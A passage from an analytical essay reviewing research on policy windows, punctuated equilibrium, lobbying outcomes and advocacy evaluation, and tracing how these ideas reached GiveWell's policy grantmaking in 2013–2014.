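Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten of the issues after two years, or on about six in ten after four. When policy did change, the researchers classed the result as "significant" more than twice as often as "modest", as punctuated-equilibrium theory would predict. The classification involved some judgement. Repealing the estate tax counted as significant, while 22 grants of about $150,000 each to help states screen babies' hearing counted as modest.

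Most of the campaigns were long, with advocates active for at least six years on 62 issues. Farm groups and their allies in Congress, for instance, reintroduced a bill to open trade with Cuba in every Congress from 2001 without coming close to passing it. A funder who pays for two years of work on a bill should therefore usually expect no results within that time.

To see whether money helped, Baumgartner and colleagues grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", whether or not they worked together, and compared the sides on each issue.

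| Resource | Issues compared | How often the side with more of it won |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mid-level allies in government | 55 | 56% |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
| Finances of associations | 64 | 55% |
| Number of members | 64 | 53% |
| Spending on lobbying | 64 | 52% |
| Finances of businesses | 37 | 48% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| High-level allies in government | 31 | 45% |

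None of these figures differs reliably from 50%. According to the synopsis by Baumgartner and colleagues, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. Whether a group was defending the existing policy predicted the outcome better than how much money it had.

They gave several reasons. Rich and powerful groups had often won earlier fights, so existing policy already reflected their influence, and there was no particular reason for the next change to favour them further. When one side put more money into an issue, its opponents often did too. Rich and poor groups also worked together, as when telephone companies that wanted to abolish a 3% tax on phone service recruited consumer and Mexican-American organisations. Since everyone on a side gets the same result, such alliances make it hard to see any link between a group's own wealth and its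 success.

The table rules out a very large advantage for the richer side, but not a moderate one. With only 64 issues, the 52% result for lobbying spending has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the true figure could be 60%. A funder who supports many campaigns would benefit considerably from winning 60% of them instead of 50%.

Money may also matter more when nobody is opposed. According to Good Authority, a political science website, business won funding for the army's CH-47 helicopters without active opposition. Citizen groups that wanted changes to the criminal justice system faced no organised opponents either, but they lacked the support to get much done. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) draws on the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups affect which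 policies the government adopts. Sunlight argues that the total spending on each side tends to cancel out, while a few well-established groups still have real influence.

A more important gap for anyone working on a new subject is that the study included only issues on which at least one organisation was already lobbying. In 1999 hardly anyone in Washington was lobbying about catastrophic risks from AI, so the study would probably have missed an effort to get the subject noticed. Its results are more informative about adding money to an existing policy dispute than about paying the first people to take up an issue.

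They do offer some support for spending on relationships. Sides with more mid-level allies, such as committee chairs and senior officials in government departments, were somewhat more successful on three of the four measures. The correlations were only 0.15 to 0.18, though, and some officials may have joined a side because it already looked likely to win.

### What a burst of attention leaves behind

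If most attention is brief, a funder might ask whether it is worth preparing for. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a rather discouraging "issue-attention cycle". Experts worry about a problem before the public notices it. The public then becomes alarmed and hopes for a quick solution but, as Kingdon also observed, tends to lose interest after learning how much a solution would cost.

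Downs acknowledged that governments sometimes create institutions while public excitement is high, and that these continue afterwards. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood (1985) emphasised this more. They compared levels of public concern with reorganisations of the US government and found that the two tended to peak together. Baumgartner and Jones agreed, and stressed that new agencies do not disappear when press coverage declines. For example, President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, near a peak of public concern about pollution, and it has outlasted many later declines in attention.

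Public concern and reorganisation peaked together, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other. Officials may reorganise for their own reasons, and some of their decisions may generate publicity. An agency can also survive for decades with a shrinking budget or under the influence of the companies it regulates. But if even some of these institutions remain effective, a short period of attention can affect policy long after it ends.

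What a surge of attention leaves behind depends heavily on the issue's prevailing image at the time. Baumgartner and Jones distinguished waves of enthusiasm, when the public wants the government to support something, from waves of criticism, when opponents draw attention to its dangers. In the United States, enthusiasm for nuclear power after the Second World War led to the AEC and a network of specialists committed to building reactors. The drawbacks became widely apparent only about twenty years later, when the programme was already hard to reverse. The country had roughly 70 working reactors at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and more than 100 by 1990, because utilities finished many plants that were already under construction.

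Pesticides followed a similar course. In 1957 the Department of Agriculture began spraying large areas of the South to eradicate the fire ant, and critics later took about ten years to dismantle the arrangements that post-war enthusiasm had produced. A new agency may therefore be a poor outcome for a funder concerned about safety if officials design it while most people want to promote the technology.

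### Neither the date nor the direction

James True, Jones and Baumgartner acknowledged that several changes could be building up in a policy area at any time, and that the theory cannot predict which will happen or when. It predicts the overall distribution of changes, with many small ones and a few very large ones.

In the budget example, knowing the distribution of changes isn't enough to predict whether a change will come next year, or whether it would be an increase or a cut. The increase of 10 could fall in any of the twenty years and the cut in any of the remaining nineteen, which makes 380 possible histories. All of them have a kurtosis of exactly 10, and the cut comes first in half of them.

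A long quiet period is similarly hard to interpret, because pressure may be building towards the threshold or there may be very little of it. In the example, anyone who knew the accumulated pressure and the threshold could have predicted the increase in year ten. But researchers rarely have a good independent measure of either, and they often infer the build-up of pressure only after policy has changed.

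## Since the 1990s: tests of how policy windows open and close

A funder who wants to act on Kingdon's theory needs to know how often policy windows open, how long they last, how predictable they are, and whether groups that prepared early do better. Kingdon had views on all of this, but he did not count windows or compare prepared groups with unprepared ones. Since the 1990s, other researchers have found some evidence that windows are partly predictable and that organised advocates have an advantage. They have learned much less about how often windows open and how long they last.

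### Six issues in the Canadian parliament

By the late 1990s researchers had applied Kingdon's framework to subjects as different as American drug policy and British privatisation, mostly without testing it. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, tested it on Canada. He divided windows into four types:

- Routine windows open on a schedule, for example around a budget or an election.
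- Discretionary windows open when politicians choose to take up something the public is worried about.
- Spillover windows open when an issue already on the agenda draws in a related one.
- Random windows open after accidents and crises.

Howlett expected the routine type to be the most common and the random type the rarest. He counted how often members of the federal parliament mentioned six issues in each of 183 thirty-day periods between 1977 and 1992. He compared these counts with press coverage, crime and unemployment rates, and the dates of major political events.

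Howlett looked for random windows using spectral analysis, which breaks a series of numbers into regular cycles of different lengths. If mentions had risen and fallen at random, no cycle would have stood out, but all six issues had fairly strong ones. Acid rain, for instance, had cycles of about six and twelve months, and capital punishment had cycles of about five and thirty months. He therefore found no evidence of random windows and thought they were probably rare.

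I don't think the test can support that conclusion. A few accidents could open windows on top of a regular cycle, and the cycle would still be visible. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened during the fifteen years he studied, but he did not check whether mentions of nuclear power jumped after either one. Parliament also has long recesses, which would create cycles in mentions of almost any issue.

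The evidence for routine windows is better. Howlett correlated the mentions with budgets, conferences between the prime minister and the provincial premiers, and throne speeches, in which the government announces its programme for a new session.

| Issue | Throne speeches | Premiers' conferences | Budgets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Native affairs | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Constitution | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
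| Nuclear power | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Drug abuse | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Capital punishment | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Acid rain | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Howlett treated correlations above 0.072 as significant, and 15 of the 18 are. But with 183 periods, the usual 5% threshold is about 0.145, and only eight reach it. Chance would produce about one correlation that high, so the pattern is probably real, though weaker than he reported. Total mentions of the six issues also tended to rise in the months before and after an election.

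Howlett found only limited signs of discretionary windows. Press coverage clearly preceded Parliament's attention on one issue, capital punishment, by about two months. He also reported that mentions of drugs rose seven months after violent crime did, with a correlation of 0.213. But the correlation at six months was −0.238, so the seven-month result looks like noise.

Spillover was strong for one of the three pairs of issues he tested, Native affairs and the constitution. Mentions of the two rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.523. Canada was negotiating over Indigenous rights in its constitution for much of this period, so these were to some extent the same issue.

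A group that times its reports to match budgets and throne speeches may still not change the law, because politicians risk little by mentioning an issue in Parliament. Howlett pointed out that earlier studies of government spending and public employment had found little sign of political cycles. He suggested that governments might take up issues on a fairly regular schedule and then drop many of them before acting.

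### Which disasters change the agenda

Thomas Birkland studied the unscheduled openings that Howlett's method was likely to miss. In *After Disaster* (1997) and a 1998 article, he used congressional testimony to compare what happened after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to Signé's summary, it mattered whether organised groups were present, whether the public was already interested in the subject, and whether the causes and harms were clear.

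Earthquakes and hurricanes can both destroy a city, but Congress discussed them differently. After an earthquake, it heard from geologists and engineers who had wanted better building standards for years and could explain how to reduce the damage next time. Hurricanes had no comparable community of experts, and the discussion was mostly about relief for the victims. In Kingdon's terms, both disasters supplied a problem, but only earthquakes had a substantial policy stream.

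The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows how an event can end a long dispute. Congress had argued for about fifteen years over who should pay for spills when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Television pictures of oil-covered birds made the harm obvious, and it was hard to blame anyone except the company and its crew. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, taking much of its content from bills that had failed.

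Nuclear accidents were harder for either side to use. People could not see the radiation released at Three Mile Island, and experts disagreed about whether it had hurt anyone. Both supporters and opponents of nuclear power were well organised by then, so supporters could present the accident as proof that the safety systems worked while opponents used it as a warning.

Birkland's research is the best general support for the idea that disasters help causes more when they have organised advocates. But he compared only a few kinds of disaster, and these differ in many ways besides how well their advocates are organised. The federal government had also run an earthquake programme since 1977, which paid for some of the expertise that Congress later heard. Government interest may therefore have helped create the organised group, as well as resulting from its work. Nohrstedt and colleagues found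 no overall link between disasters and policy change in their worldwide study, so a funder should probably not expect most disasters to help.

### Policy entrepreneurs and school choice

American states offer a better test of whether advocates make a difference, because all of them can pass the same kind of law and many don't. Much of this research is about school choice, which lets parents send children to schools other than the one their district assigns. Some versions also provide public money for private schools. The best-known contributor to this research is the political scientist Michael Mintrom. In a review of his book *Policy Entrepreneurs and School Choice*, Mossberger (2005) notes that policy entrepreneurs are important in several major theories of the policy process, including Baumgartner and Jones's as well as Kingdon's.

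For *Policy Entrepreneurs and the Diffusion of Innovation*, Mintrom (1997) surveyed people involved in education policy in the 48 contiguous states. Respondents identified entrepreneurs who promoted school choice in 26 states. Mintrom then used event history analysis, which estimates what affects the chance that a state will act in a given year if it has not already done so. The data covered six years, from 1987 to 1992, so there were at most 288 observations for each outcome.

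After controlling for other explanations, he found that entrepreneurs significantly raised both the chance that a legislature would consider school choice and the chance that it would approve it. "Significantly" here means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result, not that the effect was large. An increase in the yearly chance of approval from 5% to 7% and one from 5% to 20% could both be significant, but the second would be worth far more to a funder.

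Mintrom's method has a great advantage over most case studies because it includes the states where nothing passed. The graduate students' notes on Wikisum list two of its problems. Entrepreneurs tend to emerge where the government already seems receptive, so their presence may partly be a sign that a law is likely. Survey respondents also remember winners better than losers.

Survey respondents' poor memory alone could make entrepreneurs appear to have a large effect. Suppose entrepreneurs were active in 40 of the 48 states but made no difference, so a law passed in 10 of those 40 states and 2 of the other 8, a quarter of each group. If respondents remembered every entrepreneur who won but only half of those who lost, they would report entrepreneurs in 25 states, of which 10, or 40%, passed a law. Only 2 of the remaining 23 states, or 9%, would have passed one.

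Later research generally finds that advocates matter, though not always that they matter most. *Policy Networks and Innovation Diffusion* (Mintrom and Vergari, 1998) found that policy entrepreneurs were more likely to achieve their legislative goals if they were more involved in policy networks, the loose groups of officials, researchers and advocates who exchange ideas on a subject. *Exploring the Dynamics of Policy Diffusion* (Fleming and colleagues, 2023) studied which school districts in South Carolina opened public Montessori programmes. It found that entrepreneurs played a role, but so did more basic features of a district, such as its spending on schools. In a dissertation on education policy in the 1990s, Snook found that a state's demographics and partisanship influenced policy more than education interest groups did.

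If such features matter a great deal, researchers should be able to use them to predict which states will act. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, describes an attempt by Sude and Wolf to do this. Using data up to 2016, they picked the five states most likely to adopt private school choice from the nineteen that then had none: Idaho, Missouri, Kentucky, Hawaii and Michigan. Kentucky and Missouri adopted it in 2021, but so did West Virginia, which they had not picked. Five states chosen at random from the nineteen would include at least two of these three about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence that their model works. The model also didn't predict the year in which a state would pass a law.

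The history of school choice also suggests that policy windows recur, sometimes after a very long wait. *Seeds of Support* (2026), a working paper, quotes an account by Bedrick in which the movement won only small programmes with limited eligibility for three decades. Then, between 2021 and early 2025, more than a dozen states made school choice available to every student. An advocate estimating the chance of a universal programme from the record up to 2020 would have put it close to zero.

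This pattern largely fits what Baumgartner and Jones would expect, but it is hard to say how much the earlier work contributed. Changes in Supreme Court precedent removed legal obstacles. Support for school choice also seems to have grown, and *Seeds of Support* tests whether the early programmes helped create it. If they did, the small laws of the 1990s helped prepare for the larger ones, and a funder who judged the early laws by their immediate effects would have undervalued them.

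Mintrom (2016) made a similar argument about preparation when advising campaigners in *Achieving Quality Early Childhood Education for All*. He wrote that entrepreneurs sometimes have to wait for an opening, such as the start of a governor's term, but can do a great deal in the meantime, for example by setting up a local programme to show that a policy works. Politicians often fear policies whose effects they don't know, and many studies since the 1960s have found that states are more willing to adopt a law once a neighbour has it. A working example is therefore a plausible use of early funding, though these studies are about laws in neighbouring states, not foundation-funded pilot programmes.

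### Agenda windows and decision windows

Getting officials to take up a proposal can be quite different from getting them to pass it, though most of this research treats a policy window as a single opening. In 2015 Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer proposed dividing the process in two. During an agenda window, entrepreneurs join a proposal to a recognised problem while politicians are receptive, which leads the government to consider it seriously. During a decision window, the proposal's supporters try to gather enough votes to adopt it.

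Institutions matter more in the decision window. A government with a secure majority may need to persuade only its own members, while one that faces a hostile upper house has to bargain. In a companion article, Zohlnhöfer, Herweg and Huß (2016) discussed how to include formal institutions in the framework, along with tactics such as package deals, in which supporters win votes by adding something other politicians want.

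The charge on river barges fits this version well. The court order and Carter's support opened an agenda window, and Domenici got the charge through the decision window with a package deal that tied it to the new lock. National health insurance under Carter had an agenda window, but no proposal got enough votes to pass.

Signé describes a revision by Øvald (2024), who found that an agenda window often produces only a commitment to act, without a finished proposal. Different people then become important, especially politicians who are good at building coalitions. If Øvald is right, a group that supplied the original idea can't assume it will control the details. It may need to stay involved for another year or more, with negotiators on staff as well as report writers.

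The distinction also helps answer how long windows last. Attention after a disaster can fade within weeks. Congress took about seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill to pass the Oil Pollution Act, but it acted on Soviet nuclear weapons within weeks of Carter's briefing. These cases suggest that a decision window can stay open long after the public has lost interest. However, all of them ended in a law, so they offer little evidence of how long supporters would have had if Congress had kept refusing.

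Researchers have not produced a reliable average length for either kind of window, partly because they disagree about when one opens and closes. Brief windows are central to Kingdon's theory, but a funder who assumes that the next window for AI legislation will last six months is guessing.

### What the reviews found

Good answers are scarce despite the many studies. *A River Runs Through It* (Jones et al., 2016) reviewed 311 journal articles that applied the multiple-streams framework between 2000 and 2013, in dozens of countries. Many used only some of the framework's main parts, and researchers often used the same terms in different ways. Readers can't work out from these articles how often windows open, because one author might count a single committee hearing as a window while another might count a whole presidential term.

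Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, similarly concluded that Kingdon had helped other scholars develop theories of how policy changes, but that most of the case studies he inspired engaged with his ideas only superficially. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, called the framework one of policy research's biggest successes but wrote that it rested on "shaky foundations". According to DeLeo and colleagues, the research is still fragmented, and Kingdon's heavy use of metaphor makes it easier for people to disagree about what his concepts mean.

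A loose definition of a policy window makes the theory hard to refute. If a law passes in a quiet year, with no disaster, election or visible change in public mood, a researcher can usually still find something that might count as a window, such as a new committee chair or a newspaper investigation. If a law fails after a disaster, the researcher can conclude that the politics stream was not ready. Either explanation may be correct, but when both are available, neither outcome counts much against the theory.

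Several researchers have tried to fix this. Signé credits Cairney and Zahariadis with five testable propositions. They suggested, for example, that an issue is more likely to reach the agenda after a sudden change in an indicator, or if organised opposition is weak. They also proposed comparing windows by size and duration. Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer wrote out hypotheses for each part of the framework. These proposals make better tests possible, but they are not evidence that windows behave as Kingdon said.

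### Hindsight and missing failures

Much of the evidence that preparation helps has two problems. Researchers usually identify a window after a policy has passed, and they seldom study groups that prepared for a window that never came. The following invented figures for 200 advocacy groups show how misleading such evidence can be.

| | Prepared groups | Unprepared groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| All groups | 160 | 40 |
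| Groups that got a policy window | 40 | 10 |
| Groups that won a law | 12 | 2 |

Among groups that got a window, 30% of the prepared ones won, compared with 20% of the unprepared ones. A researcher who studied only the 14 laws might greatly overestimate this advantage and conclude that preparation was close to essential, because prepared groups were behind 12 of them, or 86%. But most of the groups had prepared, so most of the winners would have been prepared even if preparation had been useless.

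A funder cannot support only the groups that will get a window. Of the prepared groups, 7.5% won a law, compared with 5% of the unprepared ones, so a funder would have to prepare 40 groups to expect one additional law. This could still be an excellent use of money if the law were important enough, but few people who had read only about the 12 successes would guess that it takes so many groups.

Hindsight distorts the number of windows too. A researcher who recognised a window only when a law passed would count just 14 of the 50 windows in the example, and would conclude that every window leads to a law. Someone using that count to plan for the future would underestimate the chance of another window opening and overestimate the chance of passing a law when it did.

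The example assumes that preparation does not affect whether a window opens, which may be wrong. Signé discusses research by Johannesson and Qvist (2020), who found that entrepreneurs can shape how a decision is made, for instance by influencing who takes part. Khanal and colleagues (2025) argue that large technology companies have enough money and control over digital infrastructure to affect all three streams without waiting for a window. If well-prepared groups can open some windows themselves, comparing only groups that already had a window would understate the value of preparation. It is unclear how many smaller organisations can open windows.

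Supporters of the framework can fairly reply that Kingdon avoided the worst of these problems, because he included failures among his cases and interviewed people while events were under way. Mintrom's research also included states that passed nothing. Case studies can show things that statistics cannot, such as whether a senator changed position after a briefing or had already decided. Even a framework that predicts poorly may help advocates notice that they have a good proposal but no political support for it.

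These replies are good reasons to keep using the framework, but a funder can't use them to estimate how much preparation is worth. To measure that, researchers would have to choose a set of groups in advance, record how well prepared each one was, and follow all of them for perhaps ten years, including those that gave up. They would also have to record which events they considered windows before they knew what the legislature would do. The lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues came fairly close, but it covered only issues that already had advocates.

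## 2008–2015: How the theories reached grantmakers

Foundations had to make grants without knowing how often policy windows open. From about 2008, they could read short summaries of the theories, written for grantmakers. In 2011, Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, who had worked for a senator and a foundation, gave them advice on how to judge grants when politics is so unpredictable. GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, interviewed Teles, Schmitt and Frank Baumgartner in 2013. Those interviews document part of how the theories reached the largest AI funder.

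### "Large Leaps" and "Policy Windows"

*Pathways for Change* summarised six theories of policy change for advocates, funders and evaluators. Sarah Stachowiak wrote the brief, which came out in 2008 or 2009, as an evaluator at Organizational Research Services, a consultancy that works for foundations. She later expanded it to ten theories (Stachowiak 2013), and the publisher calls this longer edition one of its most popular publications. Foundation staff can also find the original six theories in Candid's *Six Pathways of Policy Change*.

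Stachowiak renamed punctuated-equilibrium theory "Large Leaps" and Kingdon's framework "Policy Windows". She gave each a short list of assumptions, some advice, and a diagram showing how an advocate's activities lead to a change in policy.

| | Large Leaps | Policy Windows |
|---|---|---|
| When it may be useful | The goal is a large change, and the group is good at getting media coverage | The group can work on several streams at once and can create or recognise a window |
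| What to pay for | Redefining the issue, recruiting new supporters, media coverage | Research on the problem, policy proposals, coalitions, the group's own capacity |

Stachowiak's treatment of capacity as a result was probably the most useful part for anyone thinking of funding early. Her Policy Windows diagram lists a group's ability to create, recognise and respond to a window as an outcome that comes before any change in policy, so a funder can look for it even in a year when the legislature does nothing.

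Stachowiak acknowledged that a summary of a page or less leaves a lot out. The name "Large Leaps" covers only the rare events in punctuated-equilibrium theory, which is equally about the long periods when policy hardly changes. She warned that the right conditions do not guarantee a large change. The first edition said that change "generally is not incremental" when all the conditions occur together, but the 2013 edition said it is "exponential, not incremental". Baumgartner and Jones's research does not support the stronger wording. In the US budget history that Jones, Zalányi and Érdi studied, exponential growth was typical of the quiet periods between upheavals.

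Her summary for funders also omits the risk that a sudden policy change can go the wrong way. For anyone worried about reactor safety, American nuclear policy did so after World War II.

In the Policy Windows summary, Stachowiak wrote that advocates need to bring together at least two of the three streams. Kingdon thought a subject generally needed all three to reach the decision agenda, so a group with two may get a hearing but still be far from a law. Stachowiak also left out how long windows last, how often they come and why they close, all of which Kingdon had discussed. A funder would need to know these things to decide how much to spend before a window opens.

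Stachowiak suggested that advocates may do better working within one broad theory than several. This is reasonable tactical advice, but both theories mainly describe how governments behave, and both can be true of the same law, so a group that chooses Policy Windows will still face any friction in its legislature.

Under Large Leaps, she advised advocates to question a policy's fundamentals instead of seeking changes to administrative rules. That advice could lead a funder to neglect the years after a law passes, when agencies decide what it means in practice. Stachowiak, Robles and colleagues (2016) later devoted a brief, *Beyond the Win*, to that period.

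### Judging advocates instead of campaigns

A funder who follows this kind of advice still has to find out whether a grant worked. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Teles and Schmitt thought this was almost impossible for a single campaign. The Hewlett Foundation supported the paper, and the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a magazine for foundations and charities, published a shorter version.

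Teles and Schmitt compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Supporters of both had spent more than a decade preparing, and both campaigns had plenty of money, a worked-out proposal and some support from business. In 2010 Congress passed health care reform, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mainly "dumb luck". If so, a funder who copied the health campaign's methods would be using methods that had also failed in the climate campaign.

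They gave other reasons to distrust lessons from past campaigns. Opponents adapt, so a tactic stops working once everyone knows about it. For instance, mass phone calls to members of Congress were once a good way to show public support, but became nearly useless when every group organized them. Interim goals can also mislead, because a small early law may satisfy politicians, exhaust its supporters and alert the other side.

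They advised funders to use spread betting, which means supporting many different organisations and strategies and accepting that most will fail. They also advised foundations to judge all their grants together, over the longest period they can manage, and to continue after a law passes, because not all reforms last. Airline deregulation survived strong initial opposition, for example, while the Tax Reform Act of 1986 was undone over the following years.

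Most radically, they suggested that funders evaluate advocates instead of particular acts of advocacy. They wanted foundations to look for "strategic capacity", the ability to notice political changes, understand the opposition and adapt. This can reverse the meaning of ordinary signs of success. For example, an organisation that keeps losing its young staff to more prominent groups may look badly run but be training people for the whole field.

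Much of this resembles Kingdon's multiple-streams theory and punctuated-equilibrium theory, especially the long quiet periods that end without warning. It is harder to show that Teles and Schmitt drew on those theories, because the magazine article has only two notes and neither cites Kingdon or Baumgartner and Jones. Teles did know Baumgartner's work, and recommended it to GiveWell two years later.

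In *how to evaluate advocacy*, Levine also concluded that donors should not try to build a single unified coalition. Since nobody knows which mixture of radicals, negotiators and organisers will succeed, he thought it better to maintain a varied and somewhat quarrelsome network.

Three Walton Family Foundation staff members, Holley, Carr and King, disagreed with Teles and Schmitt in a reply in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Teles and Schmitt had named the foundation as one that already funded in the way they recommended, but Holley and his colleagues wrote that they asked every advocacy group for a plan with measurable results. They had funded a report on how schools evaluate teachers, and when the US education secretary cited it in a speech, they counted that as clear evidence of impact. For a later report, they measured media coverage and downloads.

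A citation is useful evidence that an official noticed the report, but the official may already have held the same view, and a speech is not a change in policy. In a 2023 interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles called counts of downloads and retweets vanity metrics. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* offered a compromise, a list of nine conditions, including favourable timing, that funders can use alongside expert judgement to compare possible grants.

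Teles and Schmitt's own approach has a weakness that is hard to avoid. If luck decides most campaigns, the results of even a large set of grants are weak evidence of the funder's skill. Suppose a good funder's campaigns each have a 10% chance of success and a mediocre funder's have 5%, and each funder supports 20 unrelated campaigns. The good funder would have about a 39% chance of winning at most one campaign, and the mediocre funder would have about a 26% chance of winning at least two. A foundation's board could easily mistake one for the other, even after waiting ten years for the results.

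Funders would then have to rely on their judgement of the organisations, which is also difficult. Teles and Schmitt acknowledged that advocates exaggerate their own importance, and that rivals may judge them too harshly and friends too generously. They compared a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who learns over many years which sources to believe. A new foundation has no such evaluator and may not be able to tell whether someone it hires is a good one.

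In the Firetail interview, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and a spin every day. Taken literally, this would give an advocate about a 17% chance of an opportunity in ten years. The numbers were only an illustration, but they suggest how patient Teles thought a funder should be. He considered preparation essential because an advocate has to be ready when the opportunity comes, but he said that nobody can evaluate that preparation.

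### GiveWell's interviews in 2013

GiveWell was known for recommending charities with strong evidence, such as those that distribute mosquito nets. In *Exploring Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, Karnofsky explained why this method would not work for policy. Advocating for one policy usually means opposing somebody else's, so a funder is unlikely to find a proven programme that it can repeat. But the possible gains were too large to ignore, because the US government alone spent more on global health aid than nearly all foundations and charities combined.

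Karnofsky reported that when GiveWell looked into the subject, he and several colleagues read Baumgartner and colleagues' *Lobbying and Policy Change* on a journalist's recommendation. He then spoke to Baumgartner, talked with Teles for about seven hours, interviewed Schmitt, and read Teles and Schmitt's essay on evaluating advocacy. These influences on GiveWell are well documented, but Karnofsky does not list Kingdon among his sources, so any influence from the multiple-streams framework is a guess.

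GiveWell's *A conversation with Frank Baumgartner on 05/03/13* (2013) records Baumgartner's description of punctuated equilibrium. He said that once a stable arrangement starts to crack, the cracks can build on one another and lead to "very dramatic but rare policy reversals", as had happened with tobacco and nuclear power. He also thought it would be interesting to develop a model of how likely a given policy is to be on the verge of change, which implies that he did not have one.

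Karnofsky also wanted to know how often philanthropists succeed. Baumgartner knew of no systematic study. He thought that one would be fairly easy to do, perhaps as a graduate student's thesis, but that no scholar had a list of what the large foundations were trying to achieve. The closest comparison he could offer came from Mark Smith's research on the US Chamber of Commerce, which found that the Chamber won on about half of its ten main legislative priorities each year. The Chamber represents American business as a whole, so a small foundation should probably not expect to do as well.

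Baumgartner thought a group of philanthropists had had a huge impact on the movement to abolish the death penalty. Six American states had abolished it in the previous six years, after a long period in which no legislature had done so. But he warned against generalising from famous successes. He said that because Thurgood Marshall and other civil rights lawyers won such important cases, people overestimate how much courts usually help marginalised groups.

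In GiveWell's *Two conversations with Mark Schmitt on May 22 and June 14, 2013*, Schmitt similarly warned that an organisation's record of wins and losses can be misleading, because most campaigns fail and many people claim credit for the ones that succeed. The clearest success he described followed Congress's decision in 1996 to cut off benefits to many legal immigrants. George Soros's foundation spent $45 million helping immigrants become citizens and ran into a long backlog. It also spent $5 million on advocacy, and within two years Congress had reversed part of the law. Schmitt added that such targeted efforts had since become harder.

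Schmitt also gave an example of advocates misjudging a window. Many supporters of same-sex marriage thought the lawsuit over California's ban had come too early. By June 2013 it had reached the Supreme Court, and Schmitt thought the supporters had been wrong. Foundations had supported the movement's network of national and state organisations for years, so the movement could benefit from an opportunity that many of its members had not expected.

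Teles made the opposite mistake about immigration. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Steve Teles on June 12, 2013* (2013), he predicted that Congress would pass an immigration bill within a year or two and leave the subject alone for about a decade. He advised GiveWell to prepare for the lawsuits and regulations that would follow. The Senate passed a bill two weeks later, but the House never voted on it. Teles had said immigration was not one of his main subjects, but the forecast covered only two years and concerned a bill already before Congress. A funder new to politics had little reason to trust its own forecasts if someone so well informed could get this one wrong.

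### A decade or more of capacity building

*How to approach policy-oriented philanthropy*, published by GiveWell in November 2013, set out what Karnofsky had learned. He credited Teles and Schmitt with the view that a funder should spend a decade or more strengthening organisations so that they are ready when the right political moment comes. He said his conversation with Baumgartner had reinforced this view.

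On this view, a funder should give little weight to a change's political tractability (how achievable it looks), because that can shift quickly and without warning. A group may also find opportunities nobody foresaw, such as a small amendment to a bill or a chance to stop a bad one. Karnofsky suggested that funders instead ask, "Can I strengthen the groups that share my general perspective?" and look for issues whose advocates have less capacity than the issue's importance justifies. Plentiful funding on the funder's own side is a better reason to avoid an issue than strong opponents are, since Baumgartner had found that the side with fewer resources often wins.

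Karnofsky considered two alternatives. The first was to look for issues on which change already seemed imminent and try to influence the details. One of his advisers recommended drug policy, criminal justice and government surveillance, because existing policy in all three looked hard to sustain. The second was to give tractability a very high weight and choose issues where concrete results were likely fairly soon, even if those issues were less important. Karnofsky thought the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large American foundation, might be doing this, since it seemed to expect results in about five years.

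Karnofsky had heard people recommend long-term capacity building more often and more clearly than any other approach, and he thought it had much in its favour. But GiveWell had not checked the case studies that supporters of the approach relied on, which mattered a good deal because most of those cases were successes. He also worried that he might strengthen groups that agreed with him in 2013 but would disagree by the time they had any influence.

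The longer a funder's plan, the more likely its allies are to change sides. Suppose each group a funder supports has a 5% chance every year of permanently turning against the funder's goals, and then does as much harm as it would otherwise have done good. After five years, about 77% of the groups would still be allies, and the net benefit would be about 55% of what the funder had hoped for. After ten years, those figures would fall to about 60% and 20%. Real groups may drift more slowly, or merely become less useful. Still, a funder with a ten-year plan should probably care more about what an organisation values than about its position on this year's bill.

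In an earlier post, Karnofsky had raised a related worry about his own judgement. He thought people who work on controversial issues can easily persuade themselves that a change is better than it is, so that even a victory does more harm than good. He still decided that policy was too powerful a tool to give up. In November, his list of unanswered questions included how far ahead a funder should plan and how closely its grantees should share its views.

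### Windows, longshots and green fields

A few months later Karnofsky had to choose causes. Karnofsky, in *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas*, published in 2014, grouped the main candidates by what each had most of:

- "Windows of opportunity" were unusually tractable. He considered criminal justice reform the most promising.
- "Ambitious longshots" were unusually important, even if change looked unlikely. He favoured letting more people move to richer countries for work, and better macroeconomic policy.
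- "Green fields" had almost no other funders. Examples were zoning reform and incentives for organ donation.

Choosing a cause because it seems to offer a window relies on the kind of forecast that Karnofsky had advised against in November. He was aware of this, and repeated that long-run tractability is very hard to predict and that a funder should not simply follow the news. His compromise was to look for conditions that might make an issue easier to change "for the next several years (and possibly beyond)". Kingdon's windows are usually much shorter, so although Karnofsky used the same word, he was describing something closer to a favourable period in which several policy windows might open.

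The longshots came from the opposite assumption. Karnofsky thought it possible that any cause could eventually succeed if a funder was committed enough, and that the stakes were the easiest thing to know. By keeping both categories, he hedged and avoided deciding how far to trust his forecasts.

Karnofsky considered global catastrophic risks separately. Apart from climate change, he had not yet found a clear case where a particular policy change seemed highly important for one of the greatest risks. He hoped that experience with other causes would prepare his organisation to work on such policies if the need arose.

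### The bet on criminal justice reform

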